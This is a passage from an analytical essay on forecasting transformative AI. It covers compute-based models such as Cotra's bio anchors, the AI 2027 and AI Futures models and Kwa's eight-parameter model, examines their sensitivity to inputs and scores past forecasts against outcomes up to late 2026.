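so this model would have to write 45 trillion tokens.

The extra computation can make a large difference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. ARC Prize also tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, with two different ways of remembering its earlier work:

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning kept |
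|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort usually helped Astra a great deal when it had only notes, but hardly mattered when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so its training compute cannot explain the difference between 17.5 and 99.9 per cent.

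A smaller model given more time to reason may do the same job as a larger one, which complicates any forecast that sets a single requirement for training compute. Epoch AI has estimated that using 1,000 times more compute when running a model is equivalent to using about 100 times more in training. At that rate, 30 times more reasoning is equivalent to about ten times more training compute. A forecast that ignored this effect would be too late by about 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or one year at 10.7-fold. The substitution has a practical limit, because at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper than running the model for longer.

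### Was 2024 a change of paradigm?

Alexander thinks reasoning models were an interesting but modest change. He sees only two sharp bends in the history of AI progress. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024. He argues that the later bend was in a quantity Cotra was not measuring and was probably too small to matter in a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude. Reasoning models did not look to him like the paradigm-breaking insight Yudkowsky had predicted.

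The reply is that reasoning models were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Progress sped up anyway, because developers had found another way to turn compute into ability. Cotra's forecast relied on a stable relationship between training compute and ability, which reasoning models changed.

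Test scores suggest that the change was larger than Alexander allows. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score for a model without long reasoning rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, a gain of 6.5 points in 18 months. In Kaplan's figures, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on a similar index, though both models had the same loss after the first stage of training. If the two indexes are comparable, reasoning was worth more than three years of progress at the earlier pace.

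Part of the gain could happen only once, which supports Alexander. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could expand it with little extra compute. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as the first stage of training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. Another tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. OpenAI's charts also show a smaller return from reinforcement learning than from longer reasoning, since 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's accuracy only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Kokotajlo expected progress to slow for this reason, although METR's November results showed no slowdown yet.

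Reasoning models support Yudkowsky's warning that a forecast based on one trend will miss important changes, but not his stronger claim that AI will come from a different method altogether. They use compute in a way that Cotra's model left out. But they are still large transformers that learn by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters to reduce errors, and Genewein and colleagues class longer reasoning as a development of the existing paradigm. Developers added it to scaling rather than replacing scaling.

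### Telling a new method from ordinary progress

Yudkowsky predicted that somebody in 2040 would choose a trend in hindsight and say that everything since 2020 had followed it. Forecasters can guard against this by deciding in advance what would count as a new method. For example, they can measure a method's efficiency gain at several levels of performance. If the gain is about fivefold at every level, the method is ordinary algorithmic progress. If the gain keeps growing as performance improves, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs, a single multiplier cannot describe it. If the old method cannot reach the same result with any feasible amount of compute, the new one adds something that effective compute does not measure.

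By this standard, reasoning was more than a routine gain in efficiency. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, but it does not reason at length and scored below o1. Nobody has published an experiment showing how much more of the old kind of training it would need to match o1.

For continual learning, the gain measured by Asawa and colleagues provides a similar test. If it climbs from 25 per cent towards 100 as developers scale up models with frozen parameters, scaling can supply the ability. Sutton will have been right about what was missing if the gain instead stalls while other test scores keep rising, then jumps when somebody builds a model that updates its parameters as it works without losing earlier skills. Forecasters would then need a new estimate of the compute requirement, because the old one would apply to a method that developers no longer used.

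## Do the models hide how uncertain they are?

Critics object that every input to a compute-based forecast is partly a guess, so a median such as 2052 looks far more precise than any of those inputs.

How much the guesses matter depends on whether their errors cancel. Suppose growth in effective compute is the product of three yearly rates, and each may be wrong by a factor of 1.26, or 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. In the example with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and 3.6-fold yearly growth, that error gives a wait of about 16 to 31 years. If all three errors point the same way, the range is 14 to 47 years.

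### Single values and ranges

Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but she used single values for chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett objected that her final result did not reflect her uncertainty about those three. He had previously thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and did not think her model justified a much narrower range.

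Hobbhahn made the same criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He also changed some of Cotra's inputs, including the weights on her anchors:

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's version of her model | Hobbhahn's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
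| Computing power needed, compared with a brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 |

Changes that Hobbhahn considered modest moved the median by 16 years. His version still used single values for prices and algorithms, so he widened his own forecast by hand to account for the uncertainty this left out.

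Cotra was open about this uncertainty. Hadshar quotes her as calling her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and saying she expected that talking to a hardware expert could easily change her mind. But she did not widen her distribution to reflect these warnings. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Alexander thinks a formal analysis that put distributions on the growth rates might have shown that those rates were crucial.

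Barnett expected his corrections to both widen the forecast and push it later, because he thought chips would improve more slowly. In a comment on his post, Kokotajlo pointed out that extra uncertainty alone also makes early dates more likely. The worked example below shows this effect. In both columns, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of three. In the second, growth is equally likely to be twofold, 3.6-fold or tenfold a year.

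| | Growth fixed at 3.6-fold | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gap closes within 10 years | 1.6% | 9% |
| Median wait | 21.6 years | about 21 years |
| Chance that it takes more than 40 years | under 0.1% | 17% |

The median hardly moves, but the chance of an early date rises more than fivefold. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to expect AI later. To argue for a later date, a critic has to show that the errors are biased in one direction, as Barnett tried to do for chip prices. Using single values was an especially harmful simplification for Open Philanthropy, because it cared most about the early years.

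### Which errors matter most?

The forecast wait in years is the gap between available and required compute, in orders of magnitude, divided by log10(g), where g is the yearly growth factor. If the required compute is off by a factor of ten, the wait changes by 1/log10(g) years, however large the gap is. That is 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth and about one year at 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate changes the wait by an amount proportional to the gap.

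Raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year cuts about ten years from the time needed to grow twelve orders of magnitude. To get the same date without changing the growth rate, a forecaster would have to lower the requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 300,000. This is why Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress distorted her forecast more than her odd anchors did.

The growth rate matters less as the gap shrinks:

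| Remaining gap | Wait at 3.6-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years | 9.9 years |
| 5 orders | 9.0 years | 4.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 order | 1.8 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |

Someone who thinks transformative AI needs only ten times today's effective compute should worry at least as much about that estimate being wrong as about how fast compute will grow. If the true requirement is a hundred times, the wait doubles at a steady growth rate. An underestimate adds even more years if growth slows before developers reach the requirement. If effective compute grows 1.5-fold a year, each additional order of magnitude takes 5.7 years.

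### Other people's inputs in the same model

Unlike Cotra, Epoch AI used distributions for most of the inputs to its Direct Approach model. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, tested how much the result depended on who chose the inputs. They replaced three of Epoch AI's inputs with predictions from the tournament's 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). In the table, Epoch AI's ranges are 80 per cent intervals, and the tournament's ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.

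| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain a year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Growth in spending a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Cost of the largest run (2023 for Epoch AI, 2024 for the others) | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
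| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. At the middle of each range, the two together multiply effective compute by about 4.3 a year in Epoch AI's estimates, 1.7 in the experts' and 1.5 in the superforecasters'.

Epoch AI's range for spending growth does not overlap with either of the tournament's ranges, so replacing a single value with a distribution does not guarantee that the distribution is wide enough. But the comparison does not show that Epoch AI's range was wrong, because the forecasters had stopped updating in October 2022, before the research that Epoch AI relied on, and their question about algorithms concerned image classifiers. The superforecasters' figure for the largest run of 2024 was also lower than Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

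Even the program's randomness affects the results a little. Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs. Three of about 50 runs gave a median after 2100, and Hadshar left them out. Epoch AI's staff thought these were probably a glitch.

The gap between the model and the forecasters' own opinions was larger still. With their inputs, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65 per cent for the experts. In a direct survey, the superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent and the experts 16 per cent. The survey question was about a jump in world output, which might come well after the first capable model, but that delay is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most of the superforecasters' disagreement must concern things they could not enter into the model, such as the compute requirement or whether the method works at all.

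A distribution from one model also leaves out uncertainty about which model to use. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs gave 35 per cent by 2070 instead of 53, although that exercise also used their predictions of chip prices.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, with a timelines model to support it. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. That June the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique. The team replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

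One of titotal's targets was the shape of the curve. The model gave 45 per cent weight to a trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do 15-minute tasks. The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

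This answer is coherent, but it makes the date depend on two numbers that are hard to measure. The team later changed its median ratio from 0.9 to 0.92. If the first doubling takes five months, that small change moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite from 50 months away to more than 62.

Lifland now thinks the accelerating trend deserved more than 45 per cent. His main additional argument is that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve on all long tasks at once. But he expects any substantial acceleration to start at horizons of weeks to months, and his own estimates suggested that the formula was too aggressive for shorter horizons.

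titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied implausible values for the past. This turned out to be a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the program used

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the gain above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

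Fixing this bug delayed the median by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, the fix moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The team paid each critic $500.

Those corrections changed the forecast by more than two years. A distribution over the inputs cannot account for the chance of a mistake in the program, so forecasters can allow for one only by adjusting the result afterwards. Lifland had done so, putting his own median at 2030 when the model's output was December 2028.

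The critic titotal also argued that many curves fit the same data. Two of the example curves had three adjustable numbers each and matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique.

titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good record against data. The team answered that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that nobody can avoid acting on some view of the future. Someone who goes to law school is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years, even if they never write down a probability. This is a good defence of making forecasts but a weaker one of any particular curve, and people would plan differently for a 30 per cent chance than for a 55 per cent one.

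### The AI Futures Model's most sensitive setting

The AI Futures Model, released that same December, has 33 parameters, by METR's count. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The new model's median date for full coding automation is three to five years later than the old model's, more because of changes in the modelling than new evidence. Of the five-year difference in one comparison, about two years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could fully automate coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, a separate term for experiment compute, and revised estimates of other parameters added about a year each.

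The doubling difficulty growth factor affects the forecast far more than most parameters do. It sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and a value of 1 means every doubling is equally hard. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

The effect depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's parameters, assuming that every doubling takes the same time delays the date by only five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date is 2030.

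It also depends on how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or a hundred years would be necessary. Take a current horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling that needs 0.30 orders of magnitude of effective compute:

| Horizon required | Doublings | Equal doublings | Each 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months of work | 4 | 1.2 orders | 1.0 order |
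| 80 years of work | 12 | 3.6 orders | 2.2 orders |

If compute grows tenfold a year, the choice of trend shifts the date of the first threshold by about two months and the second by nearly a year and a half. If growth slows, as it does in the full model, the same difference in compute can take many more years to cover.

The team's published dates have moved much less than this range would allow. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines only slightly, but the team felt somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved. The stable medians are somewhat reassuring, but they come from people who keep choosing similar values for the uncertain parameters.

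### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa considered time horizon too poorly defined to determine that growth factor. In February 2026 he published a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, f, from two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

In the first equation, S is software efficiency, L is the human workforce and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do three quarters of the research tasks, the same staff can focus on the remaining quarter, which has the same effect as a workforce four times as large. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute speed up research, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

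The second equation calculates the share of tasks AI can do from effective compute, CS. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply that share rises. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

His other inputs are also ranges or trends:

- AI could already do 25 to 50 per cent of the tasks in January 2026.
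- Software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year.
- Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.
- The workforce doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10 per cent a year.

Kwa called the values educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the project.

Three of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. The time horizon trend does not accelerate, AI never automates every task, and more work on automated tasks cannot make up for slow work on the others. Another assumption favors faster progress. Kwa's formula would allow unlimited progress with unlimited compute, even with a fixed number of researchers, whereas the AI Futures Model sets a limit. He thought this made little difference over the period he was forecasting.

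Kwa's median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032. A high β or a high 1/v delays it most. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is about 2034, and Kwa thought both values would have to be high to push it past 2036. The balance between labour and compute matters surprisingly little, because both are growing fast. With the middle values of his ranges, 99 per cent automation multiplies the effective workforce by 100 but speeds up research less than threefold.

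A rough calculation gives nearly the same date without the first equation. Starting from 37.5 per cent automation and a 1/v of 2.85, the middle of each range, reaching 99 per cent takes

2.85 × log10(99 / 0.6) ≈ 6.3 orders of magnitude

of effective compute. (The odds of automation have to rise from 0.6 to 99.) At 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. With 1/v at the ends of its range, it takes 3.0 or 8.4 years. The forecast is therefore mostly a statement about two things, how fast effective compute grows and how much of it each further step of automation takes. Kwa's simplification makes this easy to see, which is its main advantage over a model with 33 parameters.

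It does not make the two numbers any more certain. Kwa could not test the model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. He also drew all the parameters independently, so their errors tend to cancel. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, links some of its parameters, such as how quickly coding ability and research taste improve.

### Is it reassuring when models agree?

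Kwa's date is close to those of the AI Futures Model, and he took this as a sign that that model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. That inference is reasonable, but the agreement is much weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, took parameter values from similar models and chose compute growth after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's.

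Averaging several models reduces only the errors they do not share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of five years, their average has an error of about 2.2 years. If most of that error comes from a common assumption, with four years shared and three independent, the average still has an error of about 4.2 years. Their forecasts would be close together but all wrong in the same direction.

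Growth in compute is one such assumption. The rough version of Kwa's calculation shows the effect of compute growing only 1.5-fold a year from January 2026. The last row assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that software progress slows in proportion.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's initial growth rates | 13-fold | late 2031 |
| Compute slows, software does not | 7.5-fold | early 2033 |
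| Both slow in proportion | 3-fold | 2039 |

Kwa thought that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His examples of a wall included slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030. The agreement he expected among models therefore depends on setting aside one of the main objections to compute-based forecasts, that this growth will slow.

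Agreement between forecasts means more when they rely on different evidence. The AI Futures team also extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation uses neither test scores nor an estimate of the compute requirement, but it assumes six years of rapid growth. The companies also need chips and electricity to serve customers, so a shortage of compute could delay this date along with the others.

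## How have the forecasts fared?

Yudkowsky subtitled his 2021 dialogue about forecasting AI from biology "The Trick That Never Works". Forecasters have compared computers with brains since the 1980s, and he thought their record was no reason to trust the next attempt. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues disagree, writing in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the method seems to have "a surprisingly good track record".

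### The dated predictions

| Forecast | Predicted event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil and Legg, about 2000 | Human-level AI | Late 2020s | Due within a few years |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | A developer can afford to train a transformative model | Median 2052 | Not yet due |
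| Cotra's own view, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar than in 2020 | Median 2040 | Not yet due |
| Direct Approach, last version | Effective compute exceeds the estimated requirement | Median 2029 | Not yet due |

Only Moravec's first date has passed, and he missed by at least 16 years. One failure and several open predictions are too little evidence to judge how well the method works. The AI Futures team reached its favourable verdict by comparing the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with what their contemporaries "probably would have said", which is a guess. These three are also the forecasters people remember, and others who used the same method may have done worse.

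The later forecasts are harder to score because they are probability distributions. The last version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57 per cent by 2030 and about 90 per cent by 2084. If nothing transformative arrives by 2030, that would hardly refute the model, which gave that outcome a 43 per cent chance.

A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one gives a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and another gives 10 per cent. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

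### What would count as transformative?

Whether a forecast was right depends at least as much on how it defines the AI it predicts as on the date it gives. Cotra told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that her definition was meant to isolate what she and her colleagues cared about, the technology's effect rather than the program's design.

Her 2020 report measures that effect by economic growth. World output grew about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Transformative AI, by analogy, is software that would speed up growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows 2 to 3 per cent a year, so AI would have to raise that to 20 or 30 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, output doubles in

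ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years

Barnett brought up this definition in December 2025, after *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) cited Cotra's forecast as an example of bad timelines. He quoted Cotra's remark that the standard is very extreme, since most economists consider even 6 per cent world growth implausible this century. He wrote that, by this standard, a median of about 2050 was still reasonable and nothing had falsified Cotra's report. His own median was about 2045.

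AI has not come close to that standard. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. One would expect small effects at the present level of use, since only about 5.7 per cent of work tasks involved AI at the end of 2025. If AI made all of those tasks twice as fast, it would save just under 3 per cent of working time and produce a one-time rise in output of about 3 per cent. Spread over several years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

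Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Suppose they are right, and AI that can do nearly all cognitive work exists in 2030 but firms need another 15 years to reorganise around it. Judged by capability, the Direct Approach would be almost exactly right and Cotra's model two decades late. But if transformative AI is dated from when its effects appear in growth statistics, it would arrive in 2045, and Cotra's model would be much closer.

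Cotra's definition falls between these tests. It concerns what the software *would* do if people used it wherever that was profitable, so slow adoption doesn't prove that the software fails to meet it. But nobody can observe full adoption before it happens, and people could argue for years about whether AI had already met the definition. A forecaster who wants a clear result has to name something measurable, such as a growth rate or the replacement of a company's programmers.

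Survey results can depend heavily on wording. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of either 2047 or 2116 for artificial general intelligence, depending on the definition.

A change of definition also complicates the revision Cotra published two years after her report. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, and moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She had seen faster progress than she expected and thought short training tasks were more likely to be enough, but she had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative". The ten-year shift is therefore partly due to the new definition, and critics can't treat all of it as the correction of an error.

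### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

There are many more results for short-term forecasts. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of progress with what he, superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and AI company leaders had expected. Some of his own numbers came from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
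| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that involve AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
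| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was off by 28 years. Todd did little better on that event, giving it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. On the two tests at the top of the table, he was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low.

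Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd reckons that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd was also too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread test scores. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent has doubled its score, and a later step of the same size takes it from 10 to 20 per cent, but Todd had thought of that step as going from 10 to 12.

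These results count against the common complaint that forecasters exaggerate AI progress. They give weaker support to compute-based forecasts of transformative AI, because most of the questions concern tests or revenue over a year or two, and hardly any of the forecasts came from a model of training compute. On the question closest to Cotra's definition of transformative AI, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

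### The AI Futures team changes its mind

The AI Futures team has published more revisions than any other forecasting group, so its record shows how such forecasts respond to evidence. In April 2025, when the team published *AI 2027*, Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work was 2031. He moved it to 2033 that July, after critics found errors in the timelines model. The team's December 2025 model again gave later dates for the automation of coding, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before then.

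In 2026 the revisions went the other way. The table shows the two forecasters' medians for an Automated Coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but after new results Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he lowered the 80 per cent success horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. Reaching the lower horizon requires about 1.6 fewer doublings, which takes about six months less at his new rate.

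By August the team had found a measure it liked better than time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and the simple version of the method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift at which coding is fully automated at 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

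5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. The doubling time is the weak point. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had the uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling time of only about two months. Kokotajlo used a longer one because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, because one unusually strong model had inflated the trend, and because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

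Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied under a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

In their latest update, published on 10 November, all the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Extending recent trends gave them dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

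Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, drew a similar lesson in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasoned that if better software has doubled overall progress while compute grows at its old rate, software must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so she put the factor at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about twelve. Cotra thought the finding pointed, at least naively, to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

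Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were revising their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because it may require data from other fields, which is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence about that step. He also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

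The changes in both directions suggest that the authors are following the evidence rather than defending a date. But an event with a 4 per cent chance under the model happened within three months, which is a sign that the model's distribution was too narrow. The authors list possible causes without settling on one. Until they know which part of the model failed, its new dates deserve less confidence than their agreement suggests.

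The *AI 2027* scenario has held up fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 80 per cent, between mid-2027 and the autumn of 2028. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

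### What does the 2020 forecast's miss prove?

Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2052, but they disagree about what this implies for Cotra's method. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that the method was sound but one input, the estimate of algorithmic progress, was badly wrong. He thinks correcting that estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close. He still calls the forecast's conclusion wrong, and accepts that one bad estimate can ruin an otherwise careful project.

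His critics reply that a forecast exists to give an answer, so a wrong answer is a failure however good the method. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's premises were clearly false in 2020, and says it is better for people to admit that they don't know than to publish numbers they can't support. He did commit to the view that her timelines were too long, and most forecasters have since shortened theirs.

Kokotajlo recalls replacing each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own soon after she released it, and getting a median of about 2030. Alexander's side takes this to show that the framework could give a good answer if the right person chose the inputs. Yudkowsky asked what the framework contributes if it can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, since a forecaster can start from an intuition and look for parameters that match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though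 he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

It is also too early to call the date wrong because, as the blogger titotal pointed out to Yudkowsky, the events in question have not happened yet. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* doubted that Cotra's dates had held up worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and a joking remark he made in 2022 implies a date of about 2028. The commenter guessed that Cotra's equivalent date in 2020 would have been about 2056. If AI becomes that powerful in 2042, the 2028 and 2056 dates will both be off by 14 years.

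To show that the method did harm, critics would need dated forecasts from a rival approach that did better at the time. A little evidence of this kind exists. Toby Ord reports that in 2017 he asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI, with no shared model. The eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. This informal estimate, made three years before Cotra's forecast of 2050, is closer to current expectations. But it comes from one small group, and current expectations could also turn out to be wrong.

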